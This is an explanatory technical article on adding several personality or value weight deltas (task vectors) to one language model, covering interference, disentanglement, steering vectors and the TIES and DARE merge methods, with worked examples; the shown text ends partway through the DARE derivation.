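# Adding several personality or value deltas to one language model at once

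## What a trait delta is and what it means to add several

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that is both highly extraverted and highly agreeable, and already has two language models, one trained to talk like an extravert and the other like an agreeable person. The developer could train a third model on examples that show both traits together. Alternatively, the developer could calculate how each round of training changed the original model, then add both changes to it at once, which needs no new data or further training. Researchers have only begun to test whether the resulting model has both traits.

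### Weights, fine-tuning and the delta

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply them by the weights, and produces a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model used in the most direct experiments on this question, has about eight billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This shifts the weights slightly, so that the model writes more like those texts.

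For personality, the texts are usually dialogues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) published 100,000 of them in *BIG5-CHAT*. They fine-tuned models on 846,304 Facebook posts, with personality scores for each author, to write like someone high or low in a given trait. They then used those models' next-token scores to adjust the output of an ordinary chat model as it replied to 10,000 everyday social situations. A model trained on this set therefore learns "extraversion" as it appears in single conversational replies that only indirectly reflect what people wrote.

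Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten copies of Llama on these dialogues, each on 10,000 examples of one end of one trait, and subtracted the original weights from each copy. The difference is a trait delta (their name for it is a personality vector):

φ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for the whole list of weights, so the delta has one entry for every weight in the model. Fine-tuning on a value such as honesty yields a value delta in the same way. To give the base model the trait, one adds the delta back, multiplied by a number α, the merge coefficient:

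θ_new = θ_base + α φ

With α = 1 this returns the fine-tuned model exactly. With α = 0.5 it gives a model halfway there, and values above 1 push past the point where training stopped. For several traits the formula becomes a sum:

θ_new = θ_base + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ

A single weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the extraverted model and 0.49 in the agreeable one. The two deltas for this weight are then +0.03 and −0.01. With both coefficients at 1, the merged weight is 0.52. With both at one half, it is 0.51, the average of the two fine-tuned models. Training moved this weight in opposite directions, so the merged value falls between the two fine-tuned values. This hardly matters for one weight, but nobody can tell from the formula how eight billion such sums will affect the model's conversation.

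Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They called the deltas task vectors because most of theirs came from tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or sorting satellite images. Adding two image-task deltas to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. One of their language experiments is closer to personality because it concerned the model's manner rather than its skill. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the delta from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

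Task arithmetic requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match produces a network that computes exactly the same thing. There is therefore no reason to expect weights at the same position in two separately trained networks to serve the same function, and adding them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning a common model changes its weights only slightly and keeps each function in the same place. So an extraversion delta made from Llama is of no use to a model from another family.

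### The Big Five and how a model gets a score

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (moodiness, proneness to worry). Each dimension has a high and a low pole, so Sun and colleagues made ten deltas, one for each pole.

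The low-extraversion delta is not simply the high-extraversion delta with its sign reversed. Subtracting the high-extraversion delta from Llama lowered its extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35 on a five-point scale. Subtracting the low-extraversion delta should have raised the score, and Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-pole deltas does raise scores, but in their table all five scores are below the base model's, with extraversion at 2.75. They also noticed that after subtraction the models fell back on disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The deltas evidently carry something besides the trait, perhaps a general readiness to chat as a person would, and subtraction removes that too.

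The scores come from a questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, between eight and ten per trait. In its ordinary use with people, as in *Predictors of grit among medical students*, a Malaysian survey, respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the researchers flip the scale for negatively worded items, and the trait score is the mean. Language models are unreliable at rating themselves in this way. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the items into interview questions ("Are you outgoing, sociable?"), let the model answer freely, and had a second model, GPT-4o, read the answers and assign a number from 1 to 5. Ten human raters scored 400 of the same answers, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. These are the scores for the ten fine-tuned Llama models, before any merging:

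| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pole | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low pole | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

The base model is already agreeable, so training towards the high pole raised its agreeableness score by only 0.45, compared with 1.68 for extraversion. This is a problem for a developer who wants both traits, because the agreeableness delta's effect could be lost entirely when the deltas are added and the questionnaire score would barely change.

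### Trait deltas and steering vectors

Much of the research on combining traits changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and leaves its weights alone. To make a steering vector, researchers typically run the model on texts high in a trait and texts low in it, average the activations at some layer for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer while the model writes. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting a path through it.

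Since both are lists of numbers that one scales and adds, it is tempting to read a result about steering as a result about deltas. A little algebra shows why that is risky. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. Adding a delta D makes it (W + D)x, or Wx + Dx, so the size and direction of the push depend on the input. Adding a steering vector v makes it Wx + v, the same push whatever the text. Now stack two layers and merge two deltas, with parts A₁ and A₂ for extraversion and B₁ and B₂ for agreeableness. The merged layers compute

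(W₂ + A₂ + B₂)(W₁ + A₁ + B₁)x

and multiplying this out produces the terms A₂B₁x and B₂A₁x, which occur in neither of the fine-tuned models. Two steering vectors in the same stripped-down network would simply add. Real networks have non-linear steps between the layers, so steering vectors can interact as well, but they do so by a different route.

One has to measure how much the extra terms matter in practice. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) did this for weight deltas that add skills rather than traits. It compared each merged model's next-token probabilities with a prediction that summed the two deltas' separate effects, and expressed the mismatch as a share of how far the merge had moved the model. On prompts about code, merging code with safety in a small Qwen model gave a mismatch about six percentage points larger than merging code with mathematics. On mathematics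 prompts the difference was 0.1 points, so the interference measured in a merge can depend on the prompts used to test it.

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two techniques directly, using each to induce the Big Five traits one at a time in the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The fine-tuning used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices. This raised the measure of agreeableness by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 13 percentage points. Steering raised agreeableness by 0.44 and lowered accuracy by 45 points. For conscientiousness, the gains were 0.78 with fine-tuning and 0.29 with steering, and only steering reduced accuracy. The comparison was not quite even, since the adapters were trained only on high-trait examples and the steering vectors came from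 pairs of high- and low-trait examples. Still, both the strength of a trait and its side effects differed between the techniques.

Relations between traits may not carry over either. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for unrelated directions, to −1 for opposite ones. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), a study of Big Five steering, reports −0.554 between the steering directions for agreeableness and neuroticism. Sun and colleagues report similarities above 0.3 across their ten weight deltas. Part of the gap probably comes from how the vectors are built. A steering direction is the activations for high-trait texts minus those for low-trait texts, so whatever the two sets of texts have in common cancels out. A trait delta is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, which leaves the common part in.

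### How a sum can go wrong

Interference is any change that one delta causes in another's effect. In the clearest case, a trait weakens. For example, the extraverted model might score 4.5 on extraversion and the merged model 3.3. Asked about its ideal Friday evening, the first might describe a party and the second a balance of company and quiet. Sun and colleagues saw something similar with weight deltas. The correlation between coefficient and trait score was above 0.9 for a single delta and about 0.58 when they merged five.

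Changing one trait can also change another, which is called a cross-trait effect. Suppose a merged model is very outgoing but answers a user's news of a promotion with a story about its own triumphs, and its agreeableness score falls from 4.7 to 3.9. Merging need not be the cause. If the extraversion delta lowers agreeableness by 0.8 when added alone, that explains the whole drop, and the place to look for the cause is the training data. A larger drop in the merged model would be interference. Distinguishing the two requires scoring each delta alone on all five traits, not just its own. Cross-trait effects from a single source also occur with steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), a steering vector for nervousness at strength 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2.

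A merged model can score well on each trait and still be worse at general tasks. For example, a user might ask for a three-sentence summary of a lease and get two warm, lively paragraphs about how exciting it is to move house. Sun and colleagues found that their merged models followed instructions less well once the coefficients of the five deltas added up to more than 2.0, so they kept each coefficient at 0.4 or below. At 0.4, each delta is added at less than half the strength that training gave it, which may explain some of the fading of traits in a five-trait merge.

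### Four views

The most optimistic view is that the deltas simply add, as they nearly did for Ilharco and colleagues' image tasks, and each trait survives more or less intact. Sun and colleagues think that trait deltas overlap and interfere with each other, but that merge rules which thin out or reconcile the overlapping entries can repair at least part of the damage. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) argue from steering experiments that the traits are coupled inside the model, since steering one trait moved others even after they had removed all linear overlap between the vectors. The last view is that one should not add trait deltas at all, but either keep a separate expert for each trait or train a single model on all of them jointly.

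## The view that trait deltas simply add

The case for plain addition starts from how little fine-tuning changes a model. Over a small enough change in its weights, a network's output moves almost in a straight line, and straight-line changes add. For an input x and a delta φ,

f(x; θ₀ + φ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here f is one of the model's outputs, such as the score it gives to a possible next token, and θ₀ is the base model's weights. The gradient ∇f lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes, and φᵀ∇f multiplies each entry of the delta by the matching entry of the gradient and sums the results. With two deltas, the change in output is α₁φ₁ᵀ∇f + α₂φ₂ᵀ∇f, which is the effect of the extraversion delta plus the effect of the agreeableness delta, with no interaction term. If personality fine-tuning stays within this range, the deltas cannot interfere with each other in the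 token scores, and merging them needs no special method.

The image merges by Ilharco and colleagues, which kept most of the specialists' accuracy, are consistent with this view. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for additivity inside the network in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They interpolated the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same starting point. At each layer, the new model's features (the intermediate numbers) were often close to the same interpolation of the two models' features. They conjecture that a pretrained network acts roughly as a linear map from weights to features. This evidence is useful for personality because it compares the models on the same input. However, interpolation gives the two deltas coefficients that sum to 1, so the finding does not cover a merge with both at full strength.

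### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the optimistic view its standard definition. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. A model has weight disentanglement for a set of deltas if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t φ_t) = Σ g_t(x; α_t φ_t) + g₀(x)

where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. In words, the merged model's output splits into separate pieces, one for each delta, and each piece is active only on its own task's inputs. Given a handwritten digit, the merged model behaves exactly as if someone had added the digit delta alone. Given a picture that belongs to none of the tasks, it behaves like the base model. The pieces need not be linear in the weights, and they need not be any good: a model can be perfectly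 disentangled and still misread digits.

To measure how far a model falls short, they take two tasks and compute the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α_t φ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂))]

The sum runs over the two tasks, and E is the average over inputs from task t. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 if they agree. The error is therefore the rate at which the model with only the digit delta and the model with both deltas disagree on digit pictures, plus the corresponding rate for the other task. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, the error was small near the base weights and grew once both coefficients passed 1.

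One might expect CLIP to owe this to the straight-line behaviour described above. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested that by keeping the ordinary deltas but replacing the network with its linear approximation. Accuracy on the merged tasks fell sharply, so ordinary task arithmetic must rely on the non-linear part of the network as well. Yet the linear version kept a larger share of what its own specialists could do. That suggested training the deltas inside the approximation from the start, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. The gradient stays fixed at its value for the base weights, and training looks for the φ that works best in the linear formula. These are their results for the smallest of three CLIP models after adding eight deltas for image classification:

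| | Average accuracy | Share of specialists' accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | – |
| Ordinary deltas, ordinary network | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary deltas, linear approximation | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Deltas trained in the tangent space | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The advantage of tangent-space training shrank as models got larger. In the largest model, the method raised accuracy from 85.1% to 88.5%. Pre-training was essential to merging. When the smallest model was fine-tuned from random weights, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as with no training. These results come from 2023 image-text models and from tasks that share very little, such as telling car models apart and reading street numbers.

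### Extraversion has no inputs of its own

The definition separates tasks by their inputs, but personality traits can't be separated this way because they apply to the same inputs. If a user writes "I got the job", the extraverted model should give an outgoing reply, the agreeable model a kind one, and the merged model one that is both outgoing and kind. In the deltas that Sun and colleagues made, the inputs overlap almost completely, since the training replies for every pole answer the same pool of everyday situations.

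On such prompts, the disentanglement error would count a success as a failure. It counts any difference between the merged model and the extraverted model as interference, but the two should differ because the merged model is also supposed to be kind.

Traits need a weaker condition, which is that their effects on the same input add up:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂) − f(x; θ₀) = [f(x; θ₀ + α₁φ₁) − f(x; θ₀)] + [f(x; θ₀ + α₂φ₂) − f(x; θ₀)]

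The additive view relaxes disentanglement by keeping a separate term for each delta but no longer requiring that term to be zero on inputs outside the delta's own task. Any disentangled model still meets this weaker condition. For example, when the input is a picture of a digit, the term for the delta trained on the other task is zero, so adding it changes nothing.

When f is the logit, a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities, adding effects multiplies odds. Suppose the base model is equally likely to open its reply with "Congratulations" or "Okay". The odds of "Congratulations" over "Okay" are 3 to 1 in the extraverted model and 4 to 1 in the agreeable model. If the effects of the two deltas add perfectly, the odds in the merged model are 12 to 1.

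As the example shows, two deltas can meet the condition for perfect addition and still give a result that nobody wanted. Anything they have in common, such as a general push towards chatty first-person replies, is added twice. Each delta's cross-trait effects also carry over in full.

Tangent-space fine-tuning looks more promising for traits under this condition than under the original one. In the linear approximation, the deltas' effects on any given input add exactly, however similar the deltas are. If a developer trained both personality deltas this way and ran the merged model in its linear form, their effects on token scores would be guaranteed to add. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not try this on personality. In their tests, the linear form made the individual specialists less accurate, and Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that it takes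 two to three times the computing time of the ordinary network.

### The interference term

In an ordinary network the straight line is only the first part of the expansion. Carrying it one step further brings in the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for two weights records how much a change in one alters the effect of changing the other. Writing g for the gradient, and taking everything at the base weights,

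f(θ₀ + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + α₁gᵀφ₁ + α₂gᵀφ₂ + ½α₁²φ₁ᵀHφ₁ + ½α₂²φ₂ᵀHφ₂ + α₁α₂φ₁ᵀHφ₂

Four of the terms after f(θ₀) involve only one delta each. They also appear when one adds that delta alone, so subtracting the two separate effects removes them. What remains is the interference:

I(x) ≈ α₁α₂ φ₁ᵀH(x)φ₂

The interference term contains the product of the two coefficients, so lowering both weakens the interference faster than it weakens the traits. With both at 0.4, the linear effects fall to 40% of full strength and the interference to 16%. This agrees with the low disentanglement error near the base weights and is a reason to prefer small coefficients, although they also make the traits fainter. Adding more deltas adds interference terms, since each pair contributes one. Two deltas have one term and five have ten, which matters for the merge of five personality deltas. Because H depends on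 x, two traits might combine well in small talk and badly in an argument.

Deltas at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero, can still interfere. Consider a network with two layers and one weight in each. Its output is w₂w₁x, and both weights start at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Suppose the first delta raises w₁ by 0.5 and the second raises w₂ by 0.5. The deltas change different weights, so their cosine similarity is zero. Each alone raises the output to 1.5, so the merged network would output 2 if their effects simply added. It actually outputs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the extra 0.25 is the interference. If both deltas instead raise w₁ by 0.5, they are identical and have a cosine similarity of 1, yet the merged network outputs 2 × 1 = 2, with no interference. The interference depends on whether φ₁ᵀHφ₂ is zero, and ordinary cosine similarity leaves H out. The two tests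 would agree if H were a nonzero multiple of the identity matrix, but a network with more than one layer multiplies weights together, which gives H nonzero entries off the diagonal.

*A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* (2024), which applies an expansion of this kind to classification models, notes that an approximation made at the pretrained weights can become inaccurate as training moves the weights away from them. The formula alone doesn't show how large a trait delta can be before the approximation becomes too inaccurate.

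Two recent papers expand the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, instead of the output. Li, Xiang and Guo (2026), in *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition*, added two LoRA adapters to a video generator. One lets the model produce video in consecutive chunks, and the other lets it finish each chunk in 4 steps instead of 50. They expected little interference because one adapter deals with noise levels and the other with which earlier frames the model can see, and because the updates were only 0.15% and 0.28% of the size of the weights they changed. The combined model matched or beat models trained in sequence on most measures, though one of those kept better lip synchronisation. Extraversion and agreeableness are not separated in this way, since both affect the choice of words in a reply.

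In *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, Moayedikia (2026) examines how much a merge raises each specialist model's own loss. Suppose the extraverted model is at a minimum of its loss. Adding the full agreeableness delta moves it away from that minimum by φ₂, and the loss rises by about ½φ₂ᵀH₁φ₂, where H₁ describes the curvature of the loss at the minimum. This expression doesn't include the extraversion delta, so the angle between the two deltas doesn't affect the damage. With small coefficients or more than two deltas, the formula does include angles, but they are measured using H. In a small study of transformers, the type of network used in language models, Moayedikia's measure rose with the damage from merging, but it predicted the damage no better than the length of the displacement did.

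The additive prediction that Zhu and colleagues used for language models is the weaker condition above, applied to the logits of the next token. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on code prompts, a code delta and a random direction of the same length added almost perfectly, with a mismatch of around 0.4% of the merge's own shift. The figure was 2.5% for code with mathematics, 8.5% for code with safety, and 9.3% for two deltas from separate training runs on the same task. Zhu and colleagues had expected the last pair to be among the most additive. Two trait deltas trained on the same situations in the same conversational style probably resemble that pair more than they resemble code and mathematics, which is a bad sign for plain addition. (Doubling up on a single task also pushes the model unusually far in one direction, so part of the 9.3% may reflect distance.)

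These percentages look small partly because Zhu and colleagues compare probability distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small difference. A ratio of 9% therefore corresponds, very roughly, to an error 30% as large as the shift it accompanies. Cosine similarity and other summaries of the weights did not predict which new pairs would interfere.

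The gap between the code-with-safety and code-with-mathematics merges also depended on the prompt's format. It was 6.9 points on plain code prompts, 0.3 points with the same prompts in the instruction template used in training, and 12.5 points in a chat template not used in training. A follow-up study attributed the smaller gap in the training template to how interference was measured. Each delta moves the model much further in that template, so the same interference is a smaller share of the movement. A personality merge could likewise show little interference in the dialogue format of its training data and more in other formats.

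### Training deltas that add better

Since 2023, several groups have studied what makes deltas separate well and how to train them to do so. Some of their methods make the network behave more linearly, which helps the deltas' effects add on any input. Others confine each delta's effect to its own inputs, which is of doubtful use for traits.

In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the query, key, value and output weight matrices in a transformer's attention modules, which move information between positions in the text or image. They found that a model fine-tuned this way stays closer to its linear approximation than one fine-tuned throughout, and it avoids the extra computation of running the approximation itself. On the eight image tasks, the merged small CLIP model reached 78.4%, against 76.3% with tangent-space training and 70.0% with ordinary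 fine-tuning. When they merged seven deltas in the language model Flan-T5-base, for tasks such as judging grammar and detecting paraphrases, average performance rose from 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.3%. This method is the easiest of those here to apply to personality, because it does not depend on the traits having separate prompts.

Yoshida and colleagues showed that linearity alone does not give disentanglement in the original sense. In a linear model, delta A leaves task B alone only if φ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B) = 0 for B's inputs, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that. Their measure, τJp (the product of a task vector τ and the Jacobian, the table of gradients for all outputs), averages the squared size of this unwanted effect in both directions:

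τJp = ½(‖φ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B)‖² + ‖φ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A)‖²)

Among the 28 possible pairs of image tasks, those with a lower τJp kept more of their accuracy after merging, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on the CLIP model. Yoshida and colleagues added a penalty on τJp to the training loss, which requires inputs from the other tasks but no labels. With all eight coefficients at 1, the small CLIP model scored 84.2% with the penalty, against 55.4% for tangent-space training without it. The penalty also helped T5-small, a language model, on four text tasks. On film-review sentiment, it raised the merged model's performance from 61.3% to 98.5% of the specialist's level. Without the penalty, a grammar task with similar-looking single sentences had probably interfered.

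For two personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, however, the inputs x_A and x_B are the same prompts. Making φ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B) small would train the extraversion delta to have no effect on the prompts where it is supposed to work, removing the trait along with the interference. A version for personality would have to penalise only the part of the change that readers perceive as agreeableness, which Yoshida and colleagues do not attempt.

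Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for the cause inside the base model. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and say that a model has Task-Feature Specialization if different tasks depend on different columns. For example, recognising cars and reading digits would share no features. They prove that, in the linear approximation, such specialisation is sufficient for weight disentanglement. It also makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal (at right angles), but they do not consider this orthogonality the cause of disentanglement.

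They concede that specialisation rarely holds in full, so they train for its visible trace instead. Their regulariser, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the loss for each layer's weight change ΔW:

Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is smallest when the columns of ΔW have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. It acts within a single delta and needs no data from other tasks, but Liu and colleagues argue that it also tends to push different deltas towards right angles, and their similarity measurements bear this out. In the small CLIP model, it raised merged accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the share of specialist accuracy kept from 77.6% to 93.9%.

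Much of the apparent gain in separation came from weaker specialists, which is why the second improvement looks far better than the first. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept gives a rough estimate of the specialists' own accuracy, which by this measure fell from about 91% to about 78%. A similar regulariser for personality might keep two traits from interfering with each other by making both of them mild.

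The theory also fits traits poorly. Warmth, exclamation marks and questions about the user can all signal both extraversion and agreeableness, so the two traits can hardly depend on separate features. Liu and colleagues offer an argument for the case where features overlap, but it assumes that the gradient on a prompt points along that prompt's own delta and therefore away from the other one. There is no reason to expect that when both traits act on the prompt.

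None of this work tested personality. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on image classification, and Jin and colleagues also tested standard language tasks. The closest experiment was by Yoshida and colleagues, who subtracted a toxicity delta from GPT-2 small. The rate of toxic outputs fell from 1.3 to 0.4 with their penalty and to 1.1 with an ordinary delta. This experiment used one delta in a very small model, and they left larger language models to future work.

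### An addition experiment with steering vectors

The clearest numerical support for additive personality comes from *PERSONA*, and it concerns activations, not weights. The experiment used steering vectors for Inventive (high openness) and Nervous (high neuroticism), first one at a time and then together, each at strength 1. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 on both traits and on Careless (low conscientiousness), which neither vector was meant to change:

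| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Alone, the Inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 and the Nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both to the starting score of 2.8 gives 11.2, the score the combined vectors produced. The same calculation predicts 88.2 for Inventive and 45.4 for Nervous, and the observed scores are within 0.6 points of both. The side effect therefore remained when the vectors were combined, but it was predictable from the single-vector results.

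Weight deltas also multiply each other's changes from layer to layer, so the result does not apply to them. The result covers only one pair at one strength. Other scores in *PERSONA* show that strength matters. The first unit of the Nervous vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points and the second raised it by another 51.2, so even doubling a single vector does not double its effect on this scale.

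A second experiment is closer to the case of a developer who wants a model to be both extraverted and agreeable. The researchers held the Outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the Compassionate vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score barely moved, from 84.2 to 86.1, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4. The traits did not interfere with each other, but the model was already very agreeable, scoring 91.0 with the Compassionate vector at zero. The last unit of strength added only 2.2 points because the score was already near the top of the scale.

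## The view that merge methods such as TIES and DARE can repair the overlap

Suppose extraversion training raises a weight by 0.8 and agreeableness training lowers the same weight by 0.6. The plain sum raises it by 0.2, which helps neither trait much. Across billions of weights, such conflicts could weaken both traits. If they cause most of the damage, a developer can find the weights where the deltas conflict, resolve each conflict by a rule, and add what is left. Sun and colleagues took this approach to personality, using two methods, TIES and DARE, from research on merging skills.

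### How TIES settles a collision

TIES is short for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *TIES-Merging*, to address two causes of interference. One is opposite signs, as in the example above, and the other is redundancy. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly without much effect on the task, and averaging one model's important change to a weight with trivial changes from the others shrinks the important one. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) calls the trivial changes noise.

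The method has three steps:

1. Trim. In each delta, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The default is 20%.
2. Elect. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and note the sign of the total, γ = sgn(Σ φ̂_t), where φ̂_t is the trimmed entry from delta t.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign. If A is the set of deltas with such an entry, the merged change is τ = (1/|A|) Σ φ̂_t, summed over A.

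The new model is θ_base + λτ, where λ is a single merge coefficient for the whole result. Here are the steps for two invented deltas with four weights each, keeping the three largest entries of each delta:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agreeableness | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Extraversion, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
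| Agreeableness, trimmed | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

On weight 1, TIES keeps the extraversion change at full strength and drops the agreeableness change. On weights 2 and 4, trimming removes a small opposing entry, so the larger change keeps its full size. On weight 3, the deltas agree, so the plain sum doubles the change, while TIES averages the two.

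This last property is attractive for traits. If five deltas share a push, such as one towards chattiness, a plain sum applies it five times. TIES with λ = 1 applies it about once and keeps changes that only one delta makes at full size.

Yadav and colleagues' best evidence that signs matter comes from eleven language tasks. For each task they trained only a small set of numbers that rescale the activations of a 3-billion-parameter model, and merged those numbers. Keeping the largest 20% of a delta's entries worked about as well as keeping them all. Reversing the signs of those largest entries badly damaged the specialists, while reversing the signs of the other 80% made little difference. When the researchers copied the signs from a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks instead of electing them, the merged model scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 for elected signs and 63.9 for plain addition.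 The jointly trained model scored 73.1.

Most of the gap between merging and joint training therefore came from electing the wrong signs. But a developer who already has the jointly trained model has no reason to merge. Yadav and colleagues tried to get the signs with less training, using a joint model that started as the average of the specialists and was trained on 32 examples per task, but this raised the score only to 67.7.

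Tuning λ mattered more than the sign election in the TIES tests. On the language model T5-base, removing the election lowered the score by 1.4 points, while fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score by 2.5.

### When the election could erase a trait

In the worked example, the TIES-merged delta has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the extraversion delta and −0.11 with the agreeableness delta, compared with 0.64 and 0.50 for the plain sum. The TIES result is mostly the extraversion delta, with a few entries from the agreeableness delta, because the one weight where the two deltas had opposite signs was also the largest in both. The example uses only four invented numbers, so it can't show how often this happens in a real model.

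When only two deltas are merged and they disagree on the sign of a weight, sign election keeps the larger entry. A delta with larger entries throughout prevails on every such weight. Trimming does not prevent this, since it keeps the same share of each delta. A higher learning rate or longer training could make one delta larger, regardless of how much the developer wants each trait. An already agreeable base model may also need only small changes to become more agreeable, which would put the agreeableness delta at a disadvantage. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) scale the deltas to equal length before merging. This removes the larger delta's overall advantage, but the wrong delta can still prevail on individual weights.

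A different risk with five deltas is that TIES can discard the largest change to a weight. Suppose four traits each raise a weight by 0.3 and the fifth lowers it by 1.0. The total is +0.2, so TIES elects the positive sign, sets the change to 0.3 and discards the fifth trait's change. If the four agree only because they share a chatty style, TIES has kept the style and removed something distinctive. The fifth could easily be a low-extraversion delta, meant to make the model more reserved.

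Two deltas can have opposite signs even when their traits don't conflict. Yadav and colleagues found about as many sign conflicts among ten models trained on the same task as among models trained on different tasks. They suspect that a large network can learn a task in many ways, so separate training runs push the same weights in different directions. Two extraversion deltas from separate runs would probably have sign conflicts too.

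The linear approximation gives another reason for doubt. Under it, the plain sum reproduces the two separate effects exactly, even where entries have opposite signs. The −0.6 entry undoes some of the extraversion, but that is part of the agreeableness delta's effect when added alone, so deleting the entry removes some of the agreeableness. The deletion may do little harm when the deltas are for separate tasks, but two traits should both affect every reply. TIES therefore seems better suited to preventing shared changes from accumulating than to resolving conflicts between traits.

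A weight-by-weight rule also does not account for interactions between different weights. In the two-weight network from the previous section, each delta changes a different weight, so TIES has no conflict to resolve. The output is still 2.25, instead of the 2 it would be if the deltas' effects were additive.

### How DARE thins a delta

DARE (drop and rescale) ignores signs and sizes altogether. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language Models are Super Mario* after finding that they could delete most of a delta at random, provided that they enlarged what remained. For a drop rate p,

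m_i ~ Bernoulli(p), φ̂_i = (1 − m_i) φ_i / (1 − p)

DARE sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the extraversion delta (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3) might become (1.6, 0, 0, 0.6). The developer then merges the resulting deltas by plain addition or by TIES.

Yu and colleagues hoped that sparser deltas would collide less often, and they do. If each delta has its own random mask, both change a given weight only a quarter as often at p = 0.5, and a hundredth as often at p = 0.9. But the surviving entries are larger, and a little algebra shows that this cancels the benefit on average. Let a and b be two deltas. The expected value of a thinned entry is the original entry:

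E[â_i] = p · 0 + (1 − p) · a_i / (1 − p) = a_i

The masks are independent, so the expected inner product also stays the same:

E[â · b̂] = Σ E[â_i] E[b̂_i] = a · b
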